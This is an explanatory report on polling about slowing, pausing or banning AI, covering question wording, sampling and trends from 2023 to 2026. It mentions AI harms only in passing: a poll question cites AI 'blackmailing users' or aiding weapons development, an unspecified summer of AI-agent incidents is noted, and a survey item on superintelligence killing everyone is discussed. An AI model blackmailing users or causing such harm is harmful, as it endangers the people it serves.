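# Public support for slowing AI and its low priority among voters

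## What do polls measure when they ask about slowing AI?

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and elsewhere have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, and whether governments should slow it, pause it or ban its most advanced forms. Majorities tend to favour caution, but few people mention AI when asked which issues matter most to them. Both results can be accurate, because people can favour a policy without considering the issue a priority. A legislator who sees wide support for a slowdown therefore still has to guess whether it will affect how people vote, including in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026.

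The idea of a slowdown reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was an early signatory, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The idea was then close to taboo inside the technology industry, as Vox recalled that August. By the autumn of 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and pauses at some of the companies that build them, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President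 Donald Trump pushed back, citing competition with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

Slowing, pausing and banning AI are separate demands, though headlines often treat them as the same. Someone who wants to slow AI may well oppose a ban. Slowing means developing AI at a lower pace, while a pause temporarily halts advanced development. A ban usually applies to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

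### One voter, several measurements

When a pollster asks, a hypothetical voter named Carol says she "somewhat" supports a pause on advanced AI. In November she votes for the candidate she trusts to bring down grocery prices.

The direction of Carol's opinion is the side she takes, and she is for a pause. Its intensity is how strongly she holds it, and "somewhat" is weaker than "strongly". Its stability is whether she gives the same answer months later. Issue importance is how much she says AI matters to her or to her vote, and she might well say "very" if a pollster asked. Salience is how much AI is on her mind compared with everything else. Her answers can all be honest even though she thinks more about the price of eggs than about AI.

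National support for a pause can stay the same while individuals change their minds, for example if Carol drops her support and her neighbour takes it up. To detect such changes, a pollster has to interview the same people more than once. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did this for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewing 1,241 adults in February–March and again in June–July 2026, but they asked about regulation and data centres, not a pause.

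Carol may also have had no view on a pause until the pollster asked. Political scientists call an answer that someone makes up on the spot a nonattitude. A related problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Neither involves lying, and Carol may have agreed because a pause sounded reasonable when she was asked.

Suppose Carol's neighbour reads every AI bill and rings his state senator about it. He belongs to an issue public, the minority who care enough about one issue to follow it, contact officials or vote on it. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, uses issue publics to explain that gun control keeps failing in the United States despite majority support because the smaller side cares more. Carol's mild support can still matter, because her senator may worry that an accident or an opponent's advertisement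 will turn it into a reason to vote against him. Views like hers, which are quiet now but easy to rouse by the next election, are called latent opinion.

### Questions about support

The mildest question is about pace. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked whether AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right. For *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Pew Research Center also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Answering "too fast" is a judgement about the world that doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law, and plenty of people think things are moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop them.

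Other pollsters present slower development as a tradeoff. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology, used a forced choice, a question that makes people choose between two stated positions. The government could keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Most people chose the rules. These respondents say they would accept slower development, which doesn't mean they want it. The question also has no option for someone who favours a moderate pace with light rules.

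Pause questions go further, and the details of the proposal matter a lot. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, respondents rated several approaches one at a time, from strong support to strong opposition. One approach was an immediate pause until safety is proven. That is a much bigger step than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, since nobody knows when, or whether, safety would be proven.

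Rating proposals one at a time also lets people back several at once. Nearly three-quarters of the sample supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported the immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both. Those positions are compatible if a slow restart follows the pause. Among people who scored lowest on the firm's test of AI knowledge, the pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development, one of the higher shares in the survey. Acquiescence would produce that pattern, but so would a group divided between people who are cautious about AI and people who are not.

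Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" to respondents and then asked them to choose among answers ranging from never developing it to developing it as quickly as possible. The firm classified 64% of adults as "not bought in". This group combines the 30% of adults who said never with those who would allow development once someone had confirmed that the technology was safe and controllable, so the 64% is not a measure of support for a ban.

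### Questions about priority

George Gallup devised the most-important-problem question in the 1930s. The usual wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into categories. Because respondents aren't prompted with a list of issues, the question is a demanding test of salience.

What exactly has she told the pollster? Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answer mixes two things: how important an issue is to a person, and how much of a problem it is at the moment, meaning how far what she gets falls short of what she wants. Write the importance of issue *j* to person *i* as *I*, and the size of the problem as *P*. Her most important problem is then the issue with the largest product:

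MIP*ᵢ* = max over *j* of (*Iᵢⱼ* × *Pᵢⱼ*)

Suppose Carol gives prices a weight of 0.4 and AI a weight of 0.2, and rates the price problem 8 out of 10 and the AI problem 6. Prices then score 3.2 and AI 1.2, so prices rank first. If inflation eases and she rates the price problem only 2, prices fall to 0.8 and AI ranks first, although her view of AI has not changed. Rising inflation can likewise push AI down the ranking, so a low figure for AI in a year of high inflation is partly due to the inflation. Changing "problem" to "issue" in the question does little to help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two versions drew very similar answers.

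The words "this country" and "today" also lead people to leave out some concerns. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) showed this in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* with a split-ballot experiment. They randomly assigned 906 American adults to four versions of the question, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment. When another group was asked for the most serious threat the world would face in the future if nobody acted to stop it, 25% gave that answer, and mentions of the economy fell from 49% to 10%. The worst fears about superintelligence also concern the whole world and the future, so the traditional question probably undercounts them too. This is an inference from the climate results, and confirming it would take a similar experiment on AI.

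In a ranking question, people pick one or a few top issues from a list. This forces trade-offs, as real politics does, but AI cannot be chosen if the pollster leaves it off the list.

Rating questions ask how important or urgent a single issue is, so respondents can give every issue the same high mark. Good Authority considers this the method's main weakness. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Someone could give both answers, which would show that they care about both issues but not which one they would give up.

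Some pollsters instead ask how much of a factor AI will be in a person's vote. The answer is still a rating, and it relies on people knowing why they vote as they do. Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested ratings of this general kind on American election surveys from 1979 and 1980. They did not find that voters relied more on the issues they called important when judging candidates, as would be expected if the ratings were accurate. Later research has given mixed results, so a large "very important to my vote" figure is weak grounds for predicting votes.

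### How a poll is made

Most of these polls now take place online, but they recruit people differently. For a probability panel, the pollster draws addresses or phone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, then invites those people to take surveys regularly. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gave three samples of each type the same questionnaire in 2021 and checked the answers against government data. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

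Some of the opt-in error came from respondents who barely read the questions. About 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. A question asking whether people support or oppose pausing AI is prone to the same careless agreement. The probability panels also had errors. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they included too many politically engaged people.

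Pollsters also choose whom to survey. A sample of all adults works well for measuring what Americans think, as Good Morning America's *How to read political polls in 2024* (2024) advised, but poorly for predicting elections. Nearer an election, firms turn to registered voters, as in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026), where the pollsters drew 1,005 people at random from a national voter file. Firms may also try to identify likely voters, which takes guesswork because people cannot perfectly predict their own behaviour and some feel they ought to say that they will vote.

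No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses. If college graduates make up too much of the sample, each graduate's answers count for a little less and everyone else's for a little more. AP-NORC weights its sample of adults to match census figures and 2024 turnout and vote choice, according to its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026).

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is sampled. For a random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, it is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or roughly three points either way for 1,000 people. Pollsters conventionally set it so that 95 samples in 100 would fall within that distance of the true figure. Weighting widens it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults in its summer round, for which the formula gives 2.7 points, but the centre reported 3.48 after allowing for the weights. Bryson Gillette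 reported 2.2 points for 2,000 adults, which is what the formula gives with no allowance for weighting, although the firm did weight its sample. The margin is much larger for smaller groups. AAPOR, the professional body for pollsters, puts it at 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 people in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). A change between two polls reflects the sampling error in both, so if each has a margin of three points, a change of less than about four could be chance.

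AAPOR also holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls, though sponsors print one anyway. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for an American advocacy group, reported a margin of 2.4% for 2,257 likely voters reached through web panels. If those panels were the usual volunteer kind, that figure is not the sampling error readers will take it for. Even for a good random sample, the printed margin understates the poll's total error because it leaves out errors caused by people who refuse to take part, people missing from the list used to draw the sample, and questions that respondents misunderstand. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the average total error at close to double the printed margin.

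Advocacy groups sponsored some of these polls. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, published the Bryson Gillette survey. The AI Policy Institute presented the results of its 2023 poll, which Vox reported, as a reason for lawmakers to act. A sponsor can choose the questions, the background text and which results to release. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it gives readers reason to check those choices. Bryson Gillette reasonably told its respondents that proponents of superhuman AI expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. It also told them that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which a sponsor opposed to slowing AI would probably have left out.

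## How many people want AI slowed, paused or banned, and has that changed since 2023?

Roughly six to seven in ten Americans now say AI is moving too fast. In a 2025 survey, a majority also supported an immediate pause, but only 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. It is harder to say whether any of these numbers has grown since 2023, because pollsters have rarely repeated the same question about slowing AI.

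### The polls of 2023

The natural baseline is a poll that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a campaigning group. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 72% of American voters preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online on 18–21 July 2023, four months after the pause letter. The sample leaned towards Joe Biden by 47% to 42%, as Vox reported, and most of its members had no college degree.

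The institute says its core mission is "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI, so it was hoping for this kind of result. Its press release is also a little careless, giving the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. Neither problem is enough to account for a 64-point lead for slowing down.

The choice of answers might explain much of this, though. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the 2023 polls, and their results vary widely. Public First, a polling firm, found 33% for slowing AI development, 39% for continuing at about the same pace and 11% for accelerating. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found 56% agreeing with a message in favour of slowing and 35% with a message against it. The AI Policy Institute and YouGov found 82% for going "slowly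 and deliberately" and 8% for speeding up, after respondents had read brief arguments.

Public First's result casts doubt on the claim that most Americans favoured a slowdown in 2023. People could say they were content with the current pace, and more of them did that than asked for a slowdown. Slowing AI did have majority support over speeding it up.

Results fell in between when people were asked about the pace of AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports on a study by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that researches attitudes to AI. In 2023, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain.

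The first major poll result on superintelligence also dates from 2023, when 63% of voters surveyed wanted regulation to actively prevent it from ever being achieved. The AI Policy Institute's second YouGov poll, of 1,118 voters on 2–6 September, produced the figure, and PC Gamer reported it in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The institute's own announcement, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, led with the 73% who wanted companies to be liable for harm from the technology they create.

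PC Gamer's article quotes a question about whether regulation should have "the goal of delaying" the technology. If the 63% comes from that question, "prevent" overstates what those voters supported, because some may have wanted superintelligence only delayed.

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether government should enforce a slower pace. In its *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, they agreed by two to one that government should make sure companies don't go too fast when developing AI models, and three-quarters said it should restrict what private companies can do when training them. By the end of 2023 there was decent evidence that voters liked the idea of slowing AI, though nearly all of it came from one sponsor.

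### Pausing and banning since 2025

In a Bryson Gillette poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of respondents were "not bought in" on superhuman AI. That figure combines the 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34% who would wait for proof of safety. The firm reached respondents by text message and through a panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Support for a ban almost certainly did not halve between September 2023 and 2025, even though the two surveys' figures are 63% and 30%. The 2025 survey offered cautious people options other than a ban, and many chose them. If the 2023 question was about delay, the fairer comparison is between 63% and 64%, which would mean that opinion on superintelligence barely changed in two years. Nobody can settle which comparison is right without asking one of the two questions again.

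In the same 2025 survey, slow, heavily regulated development was more popular than the immediate pause, which was more popular than a ban. Pollsters asked about pauses and bans again in September 2026, including in a six-country poll for Politico, and those results also depend heavily on the options people were given.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) shows a rougher version of the same ordering in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September 2026. Very few respondents thought AI should be stopped completely, and the most common view was that it should slow down. Those who did not want to stop it cited competition and the hope of medical and scientific breakthroughs. Stopping all AI is a much broader demand than banning superintelligence, so the result is weak evidence about support for a superintelligence ban.

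Most of the CBS respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. That is compatible with slowing down only if China slows too, or if the American lead is big enough to give some of it up. Respondents may well have had one of those conditions in mind, but they also may not have considered the two answers together.

### Too fast, about right or too slow?

In 2026 pollsters have asked about the pace of AI more often than about a pause or a ban. Fox News had already asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches on 12–15 December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 favoured careful development to manage potential risks to the country, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Careful development is hard to oppose, and the 80% is close to the 82% who chose "slowly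 and deliberately" in 2023.

Those voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI. The technology industry itself got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%.

A month later, Fox News (2026) asked whether the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, and support for the cautious answer fell to 59%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nothing suggests that voters had changed their minds, and the two questions differed. The December question mentioned risks and offered no middle answer, while the January one let people say that the pace was right.

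In May, 71% of respondents to a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist said AI was developing too fast, the year's highest figure for that view. Three weeks later, YouGov asked what it called a similar question and got 65%. In the latest poll, which AP-NORC conducted among 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slow (Labow, 2026).

In some polls, a sizeable group gave none of the three main answers, which affects the comparison. The last column below leaves those people out.

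| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who gave one of the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January (registered voters) | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

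YouGov's apparent six-point fall in three weeks disappears in the last column. The three answers add up to 100% in early May but only 88% at the end of the month, so the later question probably let people say they weren't sure. Pew, which had the second-lowest raw figure, has the highest figure in the last column. Every poll has a majority answering "too fast", whichever column is used.

AP-NORC's September poll came after the summer's incidents with AI agents and after company leaders had begun calling for a slowdown, but its figure is no higher than those from the spring polls. This is only weak evidence that the summer's events changed public opinion little, because the spring polls came from other firms and used different samples and wording.

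People can think AI is moving too fast without believing it will kill everyone. In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov also asked whether people agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, a claim adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Even if everyone who agreed also thought AI was moving too fast, at least two-thirds of the "too fast" group did not agree with the claim.

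Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% of adults in March said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This doesn't measure support for slowing AI, since people enthusiastic about AI could give the same answer.

### Has support grown since 2023?

No pollster has asked directly about slowing AI more than once in the same words. The questions in the table cover related topics, such as worry about AI and harm from it.

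| Question | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center (2026)) | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, with Bentley University) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Balara, for Fox News) | 56% (2023) | 63% (Dec 2025) |
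| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |

In Pew's polls, the longest series, concern about AI rose 14 points between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and the summer of 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The AI Policy Institute ran its first poll within days of Pew's 2023 survey, just after that rise, so any trend measured from 2023 starts from a high point.

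In Gallup's polling, the share who see more harm than good in AI has risen eight points since 2025 but is one point lower than in 2023. Quinnipiac's first reading dates from April 2025, when Gallup's number was low, so part of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise on daily life may be a recovery from a dip that its series started too late to record. This is a guess from two series with different questions, but it would suggest that the past year was more a return to earlier levels of concern than a new wave of alarm.

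Fox News polls don't fit that pattern neatly, since they found worry seven points higher in December 2025 than two years earlier. Pew's question may miss some of this increase, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer after becoming much more worried. In a Fox poll, she could move from "somewhat" to "very".

The closest comparison over time is between AIMS in 2023, when 49% said AI was moving too fast, and Pew in February 2026, when 63% did. Leaving out people who were unsure (19% and 16%), the share goes from 60% to 75%. The wording and samples differ, so this can't count as a trend, though a gap that size is suggestive. These figures give little support to the idea that the public has suddenly turned against AI, or that worry faded as the novelty of chatbots wore off. Most likely, most of the caution was there by mid-2023, and the view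 that AI is moving too fast has spread somewhat since.

### Party, age and sex

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. Given the sampling error for a subgroup, the true Republican share could be below half. YouGov found much smaller partisan gaps in the spring. In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and by the start of June 71% and 66% did.

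The parties hardly differed in July 2023, when an AI Policy Institute poll found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

AI seems to be becoming a partisan subject, with President Trump's opposition to a slowdown an obvious possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. As early as March, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including people who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89% and 78%, so much of the gap was in the degree of concern. In mid-September, CBS News reported that views did not closely follow age or partisanship. Within days, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

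Republicans as a group have not come to favor speeding AI up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% of adults, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The pattern by age is less consistent. In the spring, older people were more likely to want AI to slow down. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), while a third of younger adults thought the pace about right. Fox News found the same pattern in January. In AP-NORC's September poll, though, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older, the Los Angeles Times reported.

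Part of the explanation is that young adults have been changing their minds. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 30% in 2023, and the rise over the past year was the largest of any age group. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a Pew analysis (McClain and Park, 2026), also found rising concern among young adults. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

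Answers also depend on the question. When Fox News asked voters in December to choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of China, voters under 30 leaned further towards caution, while those 65 and over were readier to forge ahead. Perhaps older voters are uneasy about the speed of AI but more uneasy about China. Fox didn't test that, but a survey could easily do so by asking the same people both this question and one about the speed of AI.

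The difference between women and men is steadier. Women leaned more towards caution than men in both Fox polls. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, and 56% of women and 45% of men said AI had moved faster than they expected.

### Britain and the European Union

There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Several recent surveys have measured worry about AI in Britain, but no pollster appears to have published a British question on slowing AI and repeated it in the same words. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* reported on a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025 and concluded that the public was worried about AI and wanted it controlled, which might mean slower development or tighter rules without a slowdown. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

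In the summer, the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, also reported in *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* that British adults increasingly believed the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. One in three thought AI could put their job at risk, as did nearly half of those under 50.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported in May that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* quotes Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, as saying that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better. She may be right, but fears about jobs and unrest don't show whether people want AI slowed. Someone who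 expects AI to destroy half of all entry-level office work could reasonably want better retraining, a slower rollout or both.

Pollsters do not seem to have asked people in the European Union the same question about slowing AI overall more than once, so there is not yet enough evidence to say whether support for a slowdown there has risen or fallen since 2023.

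## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Wording can shift support by a few points or by more than forty. In a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 63% of likely voters chose a ban on AI more powerful than today's in one question and 21% chose it in another, because the alternative was different. In nearly every poll, more people want caution than speed, however the question is worded. Support for a particular measure, such as a pause or a ban, varies much more with the wording.

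A split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, isolates the effect of wording. Few pollsters have run one on slowing AI, so most comparisons are between different firms' polls, which differ in who answered as well as in wording. Those sample differences can be large. In January 2023 Monmouth University found 55% of Americans in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 41% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked nearly the same question that April and estimated 70% in favour and 21% against. Some of the 15-point gap may be a real change in opinion, since the pause letter came out between the two polls, but it is still a reason not to attribute every difference between polls to wording.

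### Agreeing with whatever comes up

The standard demonstration of acquiescence comes from Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one random group of Americans, 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another, 57% agreed with the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame. When people had to choose between the two statements, 46% blamed individuals, so the agree/disagree format had added about 14 points to that view.

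Pollsters use the same format for AI. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. At least 42% must have agreed with both. A person can want slower progress and still feel obliged to keep up with it, but a tendency to agree with any statement would produce the same figures.

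Surveys can reduce the effect of people's tendency to agree with any statement by reversing some of the statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated on a seven-point scale: "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development", a similar statement about government regulation, and the reverse, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". The study flipped the score on the reversed statement and averaged the three. Someone who strongly agreed with all three would score 7, 7 and, after the flip, 1. The average of 5 is still above the midpoint of 4, so the reversed statement removes only part of the bias. The study also measured support for banning advanced AI, but all three of those statements favoured a ban, so someone who strongly agreed with everything would score 7.

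The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey also includes reversed questions, but *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that the survey's researchers did not systematically vary the framings, because they worried about the questionnaire's length.

### Threats, benefits and counterarguments

Schuman and Presser also asked whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam arose elsewhere. Adding the words "to stop a communist takeover" raised support by about 15 points.

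In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Among registered voters, 66% said yes and 16% said no. Because the question asked what "could" happen, respondents only had to think dangerous use was possible to say yes. The question also gave two frightening examples and no harmless ones, and its yes/no format encouraged acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the question. The result is evidence that people find the dangers believable, but it doesn't show that they were already worrying about them.

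Even a short definition of AI may change the answer. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 41% expected more harm than good from it, while 9% expected more good. Rethink Priorities, which offered a wider range of answers, estimated that 31% expected more harm and 48% more good. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had led people to imagine something hostile, but noted that the polls were two months apart and that Monmouth's sample was smaller.

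Including a counterargument in the question can change the answer just as much. Payne's *The Art of Asking Questions* (1951) describes a test in which 63% of people thought that most companies could avoid laying off workers in slack periods. The figure fell to 35% when the question also asked whether layoffs were unavoidable, which presented the opposite view but gave people no new information.

Pollsters sometimes give an argument for fast AI development and weaken it in the same sentence. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that only 23% of Americans wanted fast development, but choosing that option meant accepting mistakes along with quicker breakthroughs.

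CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, presented people with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for the treaty convincing, and between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, so at least 45% must have found an argument on each side convincing. After hearing both sides, 74% favoured the treaty. That result deserves more trust than one from people who hadn't heard the opposing case.

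The closest thing to a split-ballot experiment on pausing AI dates from April 2023. YouGov had asked three versions of a question about the pause letter and found 58% to 61% support and 19% to 23% opposition. Rethink Priorities then asked a separate sample. In one version, YouGov had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed, and briefly described what other technology leaders thought. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

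Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure. That may be right, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and it got 60% support, no less than the others. So the counterargument alone probably didn't lower support by nine points. The two firms also recruited people differently, and Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to turn its online volunteers' answers into national estimates. Among people who took a side, support was 74% in YouGov's version with the counterargument and 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll. In both polls, conducted in the spring of 2023, a pause had at least twice as many supporters as opponents.

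### A middle answer

Schuman and Presser found that considerably more people choose a middle position when the question offers one. It draws people mostly from both sides in similar proportions, so the balance between the sides hardly changes. Adding a middle option can therefore reduce a majority to less than half of respondents even if nobody switches sides.

Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people in March how they felt about the current pace of AI. Of these, 57% chose "too fast", 26% "the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 15% "not sure". Without the "right pace" option, some of the 26% would have chosen "too fast", making the majority look larger.

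But a middle option cannot explain all of the difference between the polls. In 2023, people who wanted to slow AI outnumbered those who wanted to speed it up by nine to one in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but by only three to one in Public First's, which also offered the current pace as an answer. If the middle option had drawn proportionally from both sides, the ratio would still be about nine to one. The remaining difference must come from something else, perhaps the sample or the rest of the question.

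### Naming a backer or a bill

People who know little about a policy often judge it by who supports it. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students generous and harsh versions of a welfare policy. Their judgement depended most on which party they believed had backed it.

Bishop and colleagues reported in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980) that about a third of people in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had invented. Any question about a new AI bill has the same problem, because most respondents will be hearing of the bill for the first time.

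Poll questions about AI often attribute a proposal to experts. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, in which 67% favoured a pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The question said that "some experts" proposed the pause and didn't mention any experts who disagreed. This gave respondents who trusted experts a reason to say yes before they had thought about AI. The survey didn't test a version of the question that left out the experts, so we don't know how much the attribution affected the result.

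Naming a politician in the question would probably divide the parties more. A pollster could test this by describing a pause to all respondents and telling a random half that Senator Bernie Sanders supports it.

### "Until it is safe"

Most pause questions include a condition for ending the pause, and these conditions differ a lot. Verasight's pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place", which Congress could arrange in a year. The pause in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey would last until safety was proven, which is open-ended. Support was almost the same, at 67% for Verasight's pause and just under two-thirds for Bryson Gillette's. The polls used different samples, which could be hiding a real difference in support, but more likely people respond to the idea of a pause for safety without working out how long it would last.

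A proposal sounds more moderate if it has an end point or avoids the word "ban". Such word choices can greatly change people's answers. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 46% of Americans thought the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 62% thought it should not allow them, even though the two policies are the same in practice.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey contains a similar pair of questions. In one, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. In the other, 63% supported a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, even when the only alternative was no regulation. The two proposals cover different systems, and the 82% comes from an agree/disagree question, so the 19-point gap has several possible causes.

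### Four polls in one month

In September 2026, four pollsters asked Americans about slowing, pausing or banning AI and got what look like four different answers.

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office. Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published the results on 9 September.

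Public First, a British firm, polled people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico on 13–15 September. More than 2,000 people answered in each country, Irtafax (2026) reported. YouGov conducted a poll for CBS News on 16–18 September, and Quinnipiac University released a poll on 30 September.

| Poll | Who answered | What they could choose | For caution | Against | Neither |
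|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Public First, US results | Adults | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce the risks; or keep developing it for significant benefits | 48% | 31% | 22% |
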